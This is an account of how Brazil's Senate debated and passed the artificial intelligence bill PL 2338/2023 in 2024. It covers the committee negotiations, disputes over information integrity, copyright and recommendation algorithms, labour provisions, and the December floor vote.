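# The Brazilian Senate's passage of the artificial intelligence bill PL 2338/2023 in December 2024

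## The bill and its path to December 2024

On 10 December 2024 Brazil's Federal Senate approved PL 2338/2023, a bill that lays down general rules for artificial intelligence, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, had introduced the bill in 2023; Senator Eduardo Gomes wrote the version that passed. ("PL" before a number stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill. Gomes's party, the Liberal Party, happens to share the initials.)

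The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to human life and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses and allows others only if the companies and public bodies responsible for them meet extra duties. The remaining systems, such as virtual assistants and translation tools (Brasil de Fato, 2024), are subject to general rules on data protection and fundamental rights.

### From the jurists' commission to Gomes

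The Chamber had already passed an AI bill, PL 21/2020 by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, but it consisted mostly of principles. In February 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft a fuller bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. Its members included Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, and Bruno Bioni, founder of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil. The commission worked from 17 February to 8 December 2022, according to a chronology Gomes later gave the committee, recorded in Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

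Pacheco filed PL 2338 on 3 May 2023, according to the Senate's procedural record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). In August the Senate created a temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA, at his request. Gomes's June 2024 report describes the committee's job as examining the bills connected with the jurists' work. Carlos Viana, of the Podemos party, became its chair. On 23 August the committee made Gomes its rapporteur, the legislator who examines a bill and proposes the text for the vote.

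Gomes, an opposition senator, had spent more than three years as Jair Bolsonaro's government leader in Congress. He liked to recall that in that post he had passed data protection measures with votes from the Workers' Party and others then in opposition. Because the Senate's president had introduced the AI bill and Gomes was handling it, it needed support from both camps. Gomes told the committee in July 2024 that the opposition could have pushed a text through at one point, and the government a little later, but that neither outcome was the aim.

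### How a bill moves through Congress

A rapporteur who wants to change a bill substantially offers a substitute, which replaces the entire text. Committee members can then ask for *vista*, a few days to study the file, but the Senate's rules allow this only once. If the rapporteur revises his report afterwards, he files a supplementary report (*complementação de voto*), and Viana held that this does not entitle members to a second vista.

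If the CTIA approved the bill, it would go straight to the Senate floor. Urgency, which requires the floor's approval, shortens the remaining steps and deadlines. Senators may vote symbolically, in which case the chair declares the result without a roll call and dissenters can have their names recorded. A party that objects to one provision can request a separate vote on it (*destaque*). A substitute also goes through a supplementary round of discussion, and if nobody amends it there, the Senate adopts it without another vote.

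Under article 65 of the Constitution, the Chamber of Deputies reviews bills that began in the Senate. If the deputies approve a bill unchanged, it goes to the President of the Republic for signature. If they reject it, it is shelved, and if they amend it, it returns to the Senate. For example, *Of. nº 256/2025/SGM-P* (Motta, 2025), a letter from the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, sends the Senate the deputies' substitute for a Senate bill on criminal procedure. Because PL 2338 began in the Senate, senators would have the final say in Congress on any changes the Chamber made.

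### Drafts and delays, April to July 2024

Gomes released a preliminary text for comment on 24 April 2024, before any formal report. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of digital-rights groups, sent him proposals on 9 May jointly with several criminal-justice organisations and a campaign against facial recognition. Broadcasters, newspapers and music-rights societies had already written to the Senate in April asking for copyright protection.

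His first formal report followed on 7 June. Senators had filed six amendments by then, and 99 by the time he presented a new report on 18 June.

In Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Gomes complains that people who had attended all the hearings were now asking for more time. He admits that, after the last 48 hours of bargaining, he was reading out a text he did not himself agree with, and he says that anyone who wanted a change, or no regulation at all, should say so under their own name. The case for delay had some merit. Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair and a former science minister, pointed out that the hearings had discussed Pacheco's original bill, and that Gomes's substitute differed from it substantially.

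The committee gave its members more time to review the bill (a *vista coletiva*) and held three more hearings from 1 to 3 July. Witnesses included Google, the banking federation, and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. Gomes read a supplementary report on 4 July, by which time there were 129 amendments. The lawyers' institute IAB called that version extremely complex and argued that the law should regulate the technology's use through general principles.

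### Why the July vote failed

The committee was due to vote on 9 July. Marcos Rogério, a Liberal Party senator like Gomes, opened the meeting with a point of order. He argued that only six members had registered their presence on 4 July, too few for the committee to decide anything, so the vista he believed Viana had granted that day was void. Viana rejected the point, saying that the only vista dated from June and that he had merely allowed more time on 4 July. Marcos Rogério had also filed separate requests to postpone the discussion and the vote. The committee never voted on either request, and Viana declared both moot in November.

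Viana's decision as chair, rather than the procedural objections alone, stopped the bill. He announced that, after talking to Gomes that morning, he had decided not to hold a vote. He said a text that was too contentious would not get through the floor or the Chamber.

Brasil de Fato blamed the failure on lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and on resistance from the right. The July transcript supports much of this. Izalci Lucas, another Liberal Party senator, spoke with a CNI paper in hand and warned that the young people behind Brazil's start-ups could do the same work over the internet through other countries. Viana replied that a confederation he would not name had raised ten points, that Gomes had met nine of them, and that the tenth had become a public controversy. He said the various sectors would want to control the bill if senators let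 them. Gomes made the same complaint about nine points out of ten.

The other source of dispute was disinformation. Marcos Rogério said that AI itself made up the smaller part of the text and that the provisions on disinformation needed great caution. Izalci suspected that the electoral court's worries about fake news explained the hurry. Viana had insisted in June that the report did not address fake news, and in July he accused critics of alleging censorship to make money on social media. He overstated his case, because the text did cover related ground. The report that Gomes read in June took up earlier proposals to bar AI systems designed to violate "information integrity", the drafts' term for the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information. Gomes presented this as a concept from the OECD and UNESCO that protects free expression. Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party called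 integrity the central question in AI.

Gomes said nobody was in a hurry to get the bill wrong, and he also had a tactical reason to wait. If the Senate had approved the text in July, the parliamentary recess would have followed, and the bill might then have stalled in the Chamber. He counted ten Senate-approved measures already stuck there because the two houses had not reached an agreement.

### What Gomes wanted from regulation

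The bill then made little progress until November, apart from a hearing on self-regulation on 4 September. On 28 November Gomes read a second supplementary report. By his count, the committee had existed for 470 days and produced a preliminary text and four reports.

Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records the aims he set out at that meeting. He framed the problem as the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulating a technology early may stifle it and regulating it late may allow irreversible harm. He proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself, with a firm core of rights and details that regulators could adjust. He also said that aligning Brazilian law with international standards would let Brazilian companies compete on equal terms in the global market, and that the country's clean energy should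 attract data centres.

Gomes goes further in his written report, *Complementação de Voto*, where he says the new version relies more on checks after a system is in use and much less on checks beforehand. This moves it away from the precautionary European approach, whose regulatory burden he calls disproportionate, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The change seems somewhat at odds with the promise of international alignment, since the European Union had the most developed law of this kind, but he may have meant alignment on goals rather than method.

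### The text of 28 November

The law would not apply to private individuals using AI, including generative AI, for non-economic purposes. It would also exclude research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, though testing in real conditions would be covered. Two amendments by Izalci would have excluded the design and development stages altogether. Gomes rejected them, arguing that covering every phase was part of the balance between rights and innovation. The slogan about regulating only use therefore reflects the bill's emphasis but understates its scope. A simplified regime would cover public-interest projects and certain research partnerships, among others.

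**Prohibited uses.** Article 13 lists systems of "excessive risk", which the bill bans. One item covers remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in real time and in places open to the public, subject to exceptions. Gomes rejected an amendment to delete it, citing false matches that fall mainly on groups already marginalised. He added a ban on systems that make it possible to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, whatever their makers intended. (Reading aloud, he called these high-risk; the written report puts them in the banned class.)

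Article 14 lists high-risk uses, which the bill permits with extra duties, including uses in employment, education and the administration of justice. Another amendment would have exempted AI systems used in courts under human supervision. Gomes rejected it because supervisors can trust a machine's output too much, so their presence does not reliably lower the risk. Article 15 gives regulators criteria for classifying further systems as high-risk. Gomes removed large-scale deployment from these criteria, as Izalci had sought in July, and added freedom of expression. He also redefined information integrity as a means of promoting free expression, not to be used for censorship.

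A university that buys software to rank its applicants shows how the duties fit together:

- The company that builds the software is the developer, and the university is what the bill calls the *aplicador*, or deployer. Each has its own share of the duties. Building the product falls outside the law, but a trial on real applicants does not.
- Either may carry out a preliminary assessment of the system's risk under article 12. Until November this was an obligation. The 28 November text makes it a good practice.
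- If the ranking is a determining factor in who gets in, the system is high-risk. If the software only handles administrative work around admissions, it is not. Gomes had just narrowed the education category in this way.
- A high-risk classification brings governance measures, such as steps to prevent discriminatory bias, and an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the system's likely effects on people. The public takes part in that assessment only afterwards. The bill also provides for reports of serious incidents and for a public database of high-risk systems, with the regulator for the sector shaping both.
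- A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation, contest the result and obtain a review.

An employer who ranks job candidates would be in much the same position, because item III of article 14 deals with work.

Gomes removed the older, broader "right to human determination" as a separate right, merged it into the applicant's three rights, and limited it to high-risk systems. He also made the exercise of rights depend on the state of the art, meaning what is technically feasible, with a duty to look for effective alternatives. How much these rights help someone facing an opaque model would depend largely on how regulators interpret that clause.

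General-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and include those that generate text and images, would carry additional obligations only if they posed "systemic risk". The November text introduced this condition.

Gomes made the protection of authors' rights one of the law's stated foundations and told the committee that creators should receive recognition and compensation. Marcos Pontes had argued in July that the AI law should deal only with the data AI systems use, and that the 1998 copyright statute should address AI's effects on copyright.

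The published report rejected a group of amendments on labour, but when Gomes read it to the committee the same day, he announced that he now partly accepted them, so as to add training and professional development to the guidelines protecting workers. The group even included an amendment by Izalci that would have deleted the labour provisions. SEESP, an engineers' union, wrote that the substitute improved the provisions on labour rights. Data Privacy Brasil, whose founder had helped draft the original bill, regretted setbacks for workers in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) but still supported the text.

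The bill brings existing regulators into a national system of AI regulation and governance (SIA) rather than creating a new agency. The data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate the system, and a committee of experts would advise it. Health and telecommunications regulators, for example, would continue to oversee AI in their own fields. Gomes conceded that the ANPD would need investment and restructuring for this role.

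Under the bill, fines could reach 50 million reais per infraction, and a private company's fine could not exceed 2 percent of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year. Regulators could also suspend a system temporarily or permanently. Gomes rejected amendments that would have prevented regulators from combining penalties.

After the reading, Rogério Carvalho said he hoped for a quick vote. Viana scheduled the vote for 3 December and agreed with Gomes to allow new amendments until 2 December, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 23ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). Senators filed 48 new amendments.

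## The agreement that carried the committee vote, 28 November to 5 December

Few of the 48 amendments that reached Gomes by 2 December came from the government's camp. The Senate's procedural record lists 19 from Mecias de Jesus, eight from Efraim Filho, seven from Izalci Lucas, six from Marcos Rogério and four from the Workers' Party. Laércio Oliveira submitted a forty-ninth a day late, but Gomes still ruled on it.

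Some of them overlapped closely. Mecias, Izalci and Efraim each proposed that a company which merely changes what an AI system is for should not take on a new role under the law. Gomes refused all three, because a new purpose can raise the risk by itself. (An employer might take a customer-service chatbot and set it to screening job applicants.)

Senators had filed similarly worded amendments before. According to Tech Policy Press's *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, two senators met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Washington in March 2024, then submitted dozens of amendments, some in identical language. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI* (2024), an article by the news site Núcleo, adds that Senate sources called it "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments.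 Núcleo requested the lists of outside visitors to the sessions of 3 to 5 December, but the Senate's security department refused, citing the data protection law. Neither article traces a particular December amendment to a company, and allied senators may instead have shared a draft.

### Forty-eight hours

Gomes responded to the new amendments in another supplementary report on 3 December, the day set for the vote. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) shows that staff added the report to the agenda at 12:40, for a meeting listed at 12:47.

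The committee did not vote that day. Congresso em Foco reported that members from both the opposition and the government objected to the wording of two points, and Gomes agreed to give the two sides 48 hours. The outlet does not name the points, but they were probably information integrity and copyright, which *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, by Zanatta and Rielli of Data Privacy Brasil (2024), identifies as that week's new disputes. Neither side could expect to gain much by waiting, because Viana ruled out further amendments and more time to study the bill, and said the committee would vote on Thursday with or without a consensus. Pacheco put the bill on the floor's agenda for the same day.

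### What changed in the text

On platforms and speech, the text of 5 December differs from that of 28 November in four places:

- Article 14 no longer lists as high-risk the systems that internet services use to select, recommend and distribute content.
- The criteria in article 15 for adding high-risk uses no longer mention risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism.
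- Article 31 is gone. It obliged developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before a commercial launch. Those risks included harm to fundamental rights and the environment as well as to information integrity.
- A new article 77 leaves to specific legislation any regulation of online content that may affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend content.

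Under the November text, for example, a company whose video app uses an algorithm to pick the next clip would have had the duties for high-risk systems, including an impact assessment. The December text leaves it only the general duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an automated system and avoiding unlawful discrimination. A regulator who later wanted to add such algorithms to the high-risk list could no longer cite harm to the democratic process as a criterion, and article 77 would probably block the attempt anyway.

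Gomes gave his reasons at the 5 December meeting, recorded in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He called the item on internet services too generic and said its imprecision could hurt important sectors. He may well be right, but he also rejected senators' proposals to keep or reword it, including one from Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party. Rogério Carvalho proposed a version covering large-scale distribution of content by services open to minors, or affecting their rights. Gomes replied that article 13 already protected children, but its ban on systems for child sexual abuse material does not address algorithms that keep children watching.

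He justified the change to article 15 by citing freedom of expression, which he called a basic premise of any democratic society. The result is odd because the change removed risk to free expression from the criteria for high-risk systems, where he had added it a week earlier.

Some of the concessions came before the final 48 hours. Gomes's list of accepted amendments for 3 December already includes Izalci's No. 183, to take internet services off the high-risk list. The only amendment new to the 5 December list is No. 157, by Marcos Rogério, creating article 77. The deletions in articles 15 and 31 are harder to date. The deletion in article 15 came from Marcos Rogério's Amendment 153, which Gomes marked as partly accepted on both days, and Gomes dropped article 31 for the same reasons. An article from the public news agency Agência Brasil, published in Brasil de Fato, describes both deletions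 as part of the deal that made a symbolic vote possible.

Companies had won easier rules on impact assessments before that week began. On 5 December Gomes credited ten amendments by six senators with removing "excessive" requirements. He presented this as a correction, saying he had already accepted the amendments but failed to say so. Assessments remained compulsory for high-risk systems, but companies could choose their own method as long as they covered a minimum of risks, benefits and safeguards. The conclusions would be public, except for trade secrets. Gomes rejected four further amendments on assessments, saying he had already relaxed the rules considerably.

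### Information integrity

Marcos Rogério objected to the concept by asking who would have the power to say what is reliable, precise or consistent. He told the committee that the government had recently created a kind of "ministry of truth", a body able to judge what counts as disinformation, and that vague wording in the AI bill would reinforce it.

Humberto Costa thought the disagreement was artificial. In his view, the clauses concerned the companies that make AI systems and had nothing to do with fake news or the people who spread it. He thought someone who requests and pays for an article from such a system should get true information.

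The two men were largely talking about different provisions. Costa's example fits article 31, which dealt with what a developer does before selling a product, and it makes the "ministry of truth" look far-fetched there. Marcos Rogério's worry has more force against article 15, under which a regulator would have used the concept of information integrity to decide which systems to put under stricter rules. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders told Núcleo that information integrity was about more reliable systems and should not force platforms to moderate individual posts. But Rafael Zanatta, who supported the bill, told the same outlet that specialists had no uniform understanding of the concept, a problem for regulators who would have had to apply it.

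Marcos Rogério (2024), in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, gives a more formal justification for article 77, based on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the covenant, a restriction on expression must be set out in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. He concludes from the first condition that only a specific statute, not a regulator's own rules, can restrict online speech. This is a good argument against a regulator ordering platforms to take down certain kinds of post. It is weaker against the deleted item in article 14, which would have required companies to manage the risks of their recommendation systems but did not itself tell them what to remove.

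He also had the Supreme Court in mind. Under the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet statute, a platform was generally liable for users' posts only if it disobeyed a court order to remove them. In late November 2024 the Court had begun to decide whether that rule was constitutional. If it struck the rule down, platforms could owe damages for posts that no judge had examined. Marcos Rogério, who had taken part in the debate on the 2014 statute as a deputy, told the committee that only elected representatives could legitimately regulate these matters. Rodrigo Cunha, of Viana's party, argued instead that if Congress left gaps, court decisions would fill them. Article 77 only partly answers Rogério's concern, since an ordinary statute can limit regulators but cannot stop the Court from ruling on the Constitution.

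Information integrity remained in the bill after these deletions, and several senators praised its inclusion. Brasil de Fato quotes it from the list of the law's foundations, where the text links it to the "reliability, precision and consistency" of information, and again from the definitions. Gomes also rejected Marcos Rogério's Amendment 154, which he said dealt with a similar subject, and so kept the end of article 42, on reporting serious incidents.

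Marcos Rogério seems to have overstated what he had won. He read out the phrase about reliability, precision and consistency as an example of the danger, then said the text had been removed, but that phrase stayed among the bill's foundations. He may have meant the concept's use in articles 15 and 31.

Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said the deal had cut a "somewhat confusing" provision without harming the principle. André Fernandes, whose institute belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, said the deletions watered down the bill but might have no effect, because integrity remained a foundation. Both seem to underestimate the effect of the deletions. A foundation can guide a judge or regulator interpreting another rule, but it does not by itself require a company to do anything. With articles 15 and 31 cut back and article 77 added, few rules remained for it to help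 interpret.

Randolfe hoped the principle would help against deepfakes. Zenaide Maia said someone had used AI to imitate her face and voice in a request to mayors, and that some of them had believed it. Other rules in the bill address deepfakes more directly, by requiring AI-generated content to carry an identifier and by applying personality rights to the use of people's images and voices.

### Copyright

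The copyright chapter kept its main rules. A developer who uses protected works must publish a summary of them, within the limits of trade secrecy. Rights holders may forbid the use of their works and are owed payment when a commercial AI system uses those works for data mining, training or development. They can negotiate collectively, and the price must reflect the AI company's size. Only holders resident in Brazil, whether Brazilian or foreign, qualify for payment. Research bodies, museums, libraries and schools are exempt if they obtained the works lawfully, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need.

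ABES, the software companies' association, joined other business groups in a note objecting that the requirements "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible", according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund article. The article also reported that many senators' amendments would have let companies train on online content without paying. Costa took the opposite view in committee, saying that information and artistic work are inputs to the AI industry, much as iron is to metalworking, and that nobody should get them free. His comparison supports payment in principle but doesn't resolve ABES's concern about cost, since companies may be unable to afford an input even if they should pay for it. The provision on company size partly addresses that concern.

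Marcos Rogério had proposed removing copyright from the bill but did not press the proposal. By 5 December he said he agreed with the substance of the copyright rules and objected only to putting them in the AI bill. Brazil already has a copyright statute, and he argued that adding new copyright rules to an AI law would lead to conflicts in which one side invokes the newer law and the other the more specialised one. He suggested amending the copyright statute through a separate urgent bill, which Congress could pass while the AI bill was in the Chamber. Marcos Pontes had made much the same argument in July.

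Nobody in the meeting answered him on this. Randolfe defended the chapter by pointing out that the Constitution protects authors and that no earlier law, including the Marco Civil, had given them comparable tools. But the risk of conflict looks manageable. Rules written for the training of AI systems are arguably the more specialised ones on that subject, so both of the tests Marcos Rogério mentioned could give the same result. Artists also had a practical reason to refuse, because they would have given up rules in a bill close to a vote in exchange for a promise of rules in a bill that did not yet exist.

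Randolfe read out the names of signatories to a letter supporting Gomes's report, including Milton Nascimento, Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and the actress Fernanda Torres. According to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*, Paula Lavigne, president of the artists' association Procure Saber, said the right she was defending also covered newspaper articles and cake recipes.

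Gomes accepted one of Efraim's copyright amendments in full and seven others in part, and rejected four. Partial acceptance could mean very little, since Marcos Rogério's amendment was among the seven and the chapter it was meant to delete is still there.

### Workers

Workers gained less from the negotiations. The November text had already dropped rules to contain mass layoffs and a right for workers to take part in impact assessments. Zanatta and Rielli attribute these cuts to requests from the CNI. The remaining provision instructed regulators and the Labour Ministry to draw up guidelines on matters such as job losses, workplace safety, collective bargaining and training.

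Costa wanted a right to human review of algorithmic decisions about workers. He described app workers who lose their jobs without learning why, and imagined a personnel system set to hire only white applicants or to fire people for the smallest mistake. Gomes rejected Costa's labour amendment, as well as one by Marcos Rogério to remove the labour protections altogether. He said the text offered minimum guarantees and that the executive branch was the right place to develop the debate.

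Costa somewhat understated what the bill already provided. Its high-risk uses in employment include dismissal and access to self-employed work, so a dismissed driver could probably invoke the bill's right to human review. But a company could cite the context, the risk or the state of the art to offer a less thorough review than Costa had in mind.

### Gomes's list of supporters

Before the vote, Gomes thanked organisations that had backed his report. He named the banking federation Febraban, the health-sector confederation CNSaúde, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the cultural and broadcasting sectors, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the CNI.

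The support was less solid than the list suggests. Gomes himself said only that the CNI had "indicated convergence" with the text and with recommendations. The CNI had wanted a closed list of high-risk uses, which would have limited oversight to the risks named in the law, but it did not get one. The industry ministry told Núcleo that the CNI's proposals "were not fully accepted". The coalition had opposed the kind of deletions that Gomes was about to announce. Data Privacy Brasil, one of its members, had warned on 3 December against removing recommendation systems from article 14. Two days later that item was gone, but Zanatta and Rielli still welcomed the committee's consensus "very positively" and urged the Senate to pass the bill. They evidently judged that its provisions on copyright and the rights of affected people, and its risk-based structure, were worth the loss.

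Neither ABES nor any other association of technology companies appears. On 28 November Gomes had thanked Brasscom, which represents information-technology firms, for contributing to the text, but in December he did not claim that the sector supported it. The large platforms nevertheless obtained one of the most valuable changes of the week when their recommendation systems were removed from the high-risk list.

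### Who gave up what

Gomes accepted 18 of the 49 late amendments, wholly or in part, and none of the 18 came from the Workers' Party. He rejected 30, and Efraim withdrew one. The count slightly overstates the imbalance, because the government's allies were mostly defending a text that already suited them. Even so, the right obtained changes, while the government and the artists mainly kept what they had gained in the November text.

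The open list of high-risk uses was the most important provision the government kept. Gomes defended it to industry on 5 December by arguing that a closed list could give companies in unlisted sectors an unfair advantage, since they could run equally risky systems without the same duties. In exchange, he accepted a stronger duty on regulators to give reasons when they add a use. The government officially favoured the open list, but its industry ministry wanted more legal certainty for investors, and Zanatta and Rielli suspected that an attempt to loosen article 15 had federal support.

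The SIA also stayed in the bill, though by then few senators were contesting its existence. Gomes refused to give employers' confederations seats on it because he saw it as a means of coordinating public bodies. He clarified that the ANPD would regulate directly only where a sector had no regulator of its own, and he required the SIA to study periodically whether the law needed updating. He rejected Viana's proposal for duty-free zones for AI data centres, arguing that untaxed imports could discourage Brazilian equipment makers.

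The government's allies accepted the loss of the platform rules partly because they wanted the bill out of committee. Chico Rodrigues, of the Brazilian Socialist Party, told the committee that President Lula's government needed to deliver it that day. The allies also did not regard the loss as final. Rogério Carvalho described a broad agreement to vote the bill through the committee and left the remaining differences for the floor. Nobody had promised to defend every clause after the committee vote. Randolfe said he meant to contest Amendments 153 and 157 on the floor, and Marcos Rogério said he expected to argue again about both information integrity and copyright.

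The meeting on 5 December lasted 78 minutes. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) lists 16 members present besides Viana. Marcos Pontes, one of the bill's more technical critics, was absent. Eight senators spoke in the discussion, and none opposed the report. Izalci, who had opposed the July version, was pleased that Gomes had accepted ten of his amendments. Rodrigo Cunha regretted that most of his own had failed but did not object to the vote.

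Viana then said, speaking by his account for every senator on the committee, that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity. He had insisted in June that the report had nothing to do with fake news. Marcos Rogério had spent part of the morning attacking the concept of information integrity, but no one protested. Viana called the symbolic vote and declared the report approved. The committee then approved two requests for urgency, one from Randolfe and one from Rogério Carvalho, and Gomes's substitute went to the floor as Amendment 199.

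## The Senate floor, 5 to 10 December 2024

Pacheco had intended the whole Senate to vote on the bill on 5 December, within hours of the committee vote. Senators approved urgent consideration of the bill that day but postponed the vote on it until Tuesday, 10 December.

### Why the vote waited until Tuesday

Plínio Valério, of the PSDB party, thought the 51 of 81 senators shown on the board were too few to settle something that would affect millions of people. He opposed urgency and was willing to discuss the bill that day but not to vote on it, according to Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024). Jorge Seif, of the Liberal Party, doubted that all the registered senators were in the room. His main complaint was that he could not vote with a clear conscience before reading the text, and he recalled criticising the Chamber for approving a long tax reform that nobody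 had read. Eduardo Girão, of the Novo party, who had not sat on the committee and had not yet seen the text, asked for two weeks.

Randolfe Rodrigues suspected that the senators asking for more time were stalling because they wanted no regulation of AI at all. He said every senator had known about the committee and could have attended it. His suspicion may be fair to Girão, who asked for more time again on the 10th and then voted against the bill. It seems unfair to Seif and Valério, who are not recorded as opposing it. The text was also new. Rogerio Marinho, one of the Liberal Party's leaders, told the floor that he and Marcos Rogério had been working on it with Gomes until minutes before the committee voted, so attending the earlier hearings would not have given anyone a chance to read it.

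Some senators on the right also wanted a law quickly. Damares Alves, of the Republicanos party, wanted one to protect children, and spoke of a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with an AI system.

Pacheco proposed approving urgency at once and voting on the bill on Tuesday, which he thought gave everyone reasonable time to read it. He could offer little more time because Congress had two working weeks left and also had to deal with the tax reform, a package of spending cuts and the budget. Girão pointed out afterwards that the Senate's rules put an urgent bill on the agenda of the second ordinary session after the urgency vote, which he took to mean Wednesday. Pacheco replied that the floor often waived this interval by agreement, including for bills Girão had cared about. He recorded Girão's vote against urgency and kept the vote on the bill on Tuesday.

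### Gomes's speech and his figures

Gomes then defended the bill, which he said had reached the floor in his ninth report, after 520 days of debate, more than 80 public hearings and more than 290 amendments. He told senators that both camps had arrived "sufficiently" displeased, which he took as a good sign. He argued that the worst regulation is no regulation, because without a law, matters are left to chance and other people's interpretations. He also warned against turning a technology bill into a miniature constituent assembly that tries to settle all the world's problems at once, because the delay would suit people who profit from online gambling, violence and deepfakes.

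He told his colleagues that 70 percent of those who had questioned him or passed on news about the bill since the day before had got it wrong. He also thought Congress would soon need a faster way to make law on digital subjects, because it always acted late.

Most of his numbers were too high:

- A week earlier he had counted 470 days since the committee began, which makes 477 on 5 December. Counting from the day Pacheco filed the bill gives 582. Humberto Costa, speaking next, said 560.
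- The procedural record kept by Senado Federal lists 14 committee hearings. Pacheco later added 12 by the jurists' commission and one debate on the Senate floor, for a total of 27. Gomes may have been including private meetings, but he said public hearings.
- Senators had filed 198 amendments in committee. The numbering reached 244 by 10 December, and that includes Gomes's own substitute. His floor report on the 10th gave 189 for the committee, possibly 198 with two digits swapped. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) was closer, with "almost 200".

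None of this makes the debate a short one. Twenty-seven hearings are a lot, and he didn't need the other 53.

Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) also quoted, without comment, Gomes's remark that the text was the only one under discussion in Latin America that could respond to the problem. This was not literally true, because Chile's government had sent its congress a risk-based AI bill in May 2024 and Peru had enacted a short AI law in July 2023. But Peru's law is mostly a statement of principles, and Chile's bill had not yet passed either house, so he could reasonably have said that Brazil's was the most advanced of the detailed bills.

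The claim that both sides were unhappy is harder to test, and it proves little, since a bad text can annoy everybody as easily as a balanced one can. The two sides also didn't sound very unhappy that day. Costa called the bill mature and wanted an immediate vote, and Marcos Rogério said he was content with Gomes's work.

### Girão's request for another debate

When the bill came up on 10 December, Girão asked for a special debate session before any vote. He suggested holding it the following Monday and voting on the Tuesday. Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024) lists the eleven organisations he wanted to invite. All represent business interests, including software companies, data centres, industry, commerce and agribusiness. He proposed no artists, trade unions or digital-rights groups.

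Pacheco refused. He cited the hearings already held, including the committee's, which any senator could have attended, and the 11 June floor debate on AI, which he said had met Girão's request. He added that he had postponed the vote the week before partly because Girão wanted time to study the text. He conceded that the bill was complex and had many articles, but said five days were enough to examine it.

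Gomes said the organisations on the list had all been heard at least five times. The record of hearings does not support this claim, but it also weakens Girão's case. Seven of the eleven organisations had sent a witness to the committee, and the software companies' association ABES and the industry confederation CNI had each done so twice. The data-centre association, São Paulo's commerce federation and the two agribusiness groups had sent none. Girão could still fairly say that all those hearings had dealt with earlier drafts.

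### The floor amendments

Senators filed 45 amendments on the floor, numbered 200 to 244. Esperidião Amin, of the Progressistas party, filed 30 of them and withdrew 14 the day before the vote. Gomes's floor report recommended rejecting the remaining 31. Many reopened questions the committee had just settled, and in response he usually cited the committee's decision.

Gomes kept closely to the agreement. On information integrity, he rejected both Amin's Amendment 201, which would have removed every mention of the concept from the bill, and Costa's Amendment 218, which would have restored the provisions on it that the committee had cut from articles 15 and 31. He also rejected Costa's two other amendments, one to put internet services back on the high-risk list and one to guarantee human review when an automated system punishes or dismisses a worker.

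Amin's remaining amendments would have changed the bill the most. One would have deleted the chapter on the rights of people affected by AI, and another would have replaced the bill with a 16-article text. A third would have exempted systems that businesses use internally, that have no contact with people, or that pose no risk. Gomes answered that every AI system relates to people at least indirectly, and that the bill already placed few duties on harmless systems.

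Gomes rejected all six amendments that Amin, Mecias de Jesus and the Liberal Party's Carlos Portinho had proposed to change or delete the copyright rules. In the speech after his report, he said the rules were more than a concession to artists, because lawyers, doctors and academics also earn a living from what they write, and anyone who makes money from their material should respect their right to it. He said the bill was neither left-wing nor right-wing but belonged to humanity, and ended by wishing that machines would become "ever more machines" and humans ever more human.

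### Three requests for a separate vote

Three parties asked for a separate vote on an amendment that Gomes had rejected:

- The Liberal Party chose Portinho's Amendment 229, which concerned copyright.
- The Workers' Party chose Amendment 243, by Rogério Carvalho and others, which dealt with AI systems that put minors at risk. Damares and several other senators outside the left supported it.
- Progressistas chose Amin's Amendment 239. It would have added criteria for deciding what counts as high-risk. It would also have changed one of the ANPD's powers in article 46 and deleted article 47, on the ground that the two articles concentrated too much power. Gomes replied that they were needed to cover economic activities that have no regulator of their own.

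The parties withdrew all three requests. Gomes said the withdrawals were part of the agreement behind the postponement, and that nobody would lose because the Chamber could improve the text and the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025. Portinho confirmed with him that everyone was withdrawing, then withdrew the Liberal Party's request. Carvalho withdrew his party's as soon as the chair asked.

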